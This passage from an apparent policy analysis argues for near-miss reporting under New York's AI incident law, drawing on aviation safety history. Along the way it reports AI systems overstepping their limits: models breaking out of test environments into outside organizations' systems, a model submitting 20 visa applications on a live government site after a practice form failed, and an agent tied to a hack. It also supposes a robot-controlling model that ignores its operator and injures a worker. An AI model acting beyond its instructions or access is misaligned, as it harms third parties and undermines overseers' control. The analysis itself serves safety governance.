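The sponsors kept their deadline, but it now applies to fewer events. Most of the events no longer covered are near misses, which could have led to serious harm but did not. The lower casualty threshold makes up for little of this lost coverage. It matters most for disasters with 51 to 99 casualties, which the June bill would normally have covered already as evidence of increased risk.

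The final law is broader than the June bill in one respect. Suppose a frontier model directing a warehouse robot ignores its operator's commands and breaks a worker's arm. If this counts as a loss of control, the final law requires the developer to report it, because any bodily injury is enough. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to report the accident only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

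### The case for reporting near misses

A 1974 plane crash shows what can happen when an industry keeps near misses private. That December, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

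The United States set up a national reporting system for such events soon afterward. NASA has run it since 1976 and removes the names of pilots, controllers and others who report mistakes and hazards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out, also used aviation as an example. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report suggested a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the systems used for aircraft and medicines.

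AI companies have already learned from one another's near misses, but only by chance. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs, which it might not have done if OpenAI had said nothing. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three of its models had entered the live systems of three organizations, in incidents going back to April. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

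In September 2026 the research organization GovAI recommended that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. OpenAI notified European Union authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

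Reports of near misses would also give lawmakers more evidence. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform future policies. A definition that mostly limits reportable incidents to those in which someone has died will produce little evidence, and that evidence will come late.

### The risk of too many reports

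The argument against a broad reporting duty is that an agency can receive more reports than it can use. American banks file millions of reports of suspicious activity a year, partly because they can be penalized for missing a suspicious transaction but seldom for reporting an innocent one. DFS supervises many of those banks and knows the problem well. DIGIT had one full-time employee in September, so it would struggle to sort important reports from trivial ones.

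Many AI near misses are also hard to classify. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. The model had acted outside its instructions on a live government website, but it is difficult to call the unfinished applications a catastrophe. A broad rule would also have to specify whether this was one event or 20.

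A vague rule can take years to clarify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compared the phrase "critical safety incident" in a proposed federal framework with the trouble defining a reportable incident under a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition was still not settled.

These objections are strongest against a duty like the one in the June bill, which required a company to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had increased at all, and weaker against a short list of specific events. Federal aviation rules, for example, require airlines to immediately report events such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt, and the crew does not have to estimate how much the event increased the risk of a crash.

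New York could list specific incidents that companies must report: the theft of a frontier model's weights and any case in which a model leaves a test environment and enters an outsider's systems without permission. These reports would probably not overwhelm DIGIT. Anthropic's three break-ins amount to about one in every 47,000 test runs it reviewed, although companies will run more tests as they use more agents. The list would miss some new kinds of failure, so DIGIT would need to update it. The bill that Gounardes and Wright introduced in October would instead require companies to report a significant increase in a model's risk. That would cover unfamiliar dangers but bring back much of the June bill's uncertainty.

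The federal government may act first. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

### Reporting without fear of a lawsuit

Aviation's experience also suggests that companies will be more candid if their reports cannot easily be used against them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's license, first ran the reporting program but handed it to NASA because people were reluctant to confess to their regulator. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

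The comparison with aviation has limits. Thousands of pilots can report anonymously, but there are so few AI companies that an expert could often guess which one a report came from. Aviation also has shared standards for describing and investigating incidents, which Matias and Zhang say AI still lacks.

They argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend systems that make reporting less of a burden. But filling in a form is a small burden compared with a lawsuit. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack though SB 53 did not require it to, and in November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to disclose an event that the law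 does not require the company to report.

GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. A full amnesty would go too far, because a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by filing a short report on time. New York could instead bar the state from using a near-miss report as evidence for a fine, while leaving the Attorney General free to sue over what she finds by other means. This protection would have to come from her or the Legislature, because DIGIT does not control her lawsuits.
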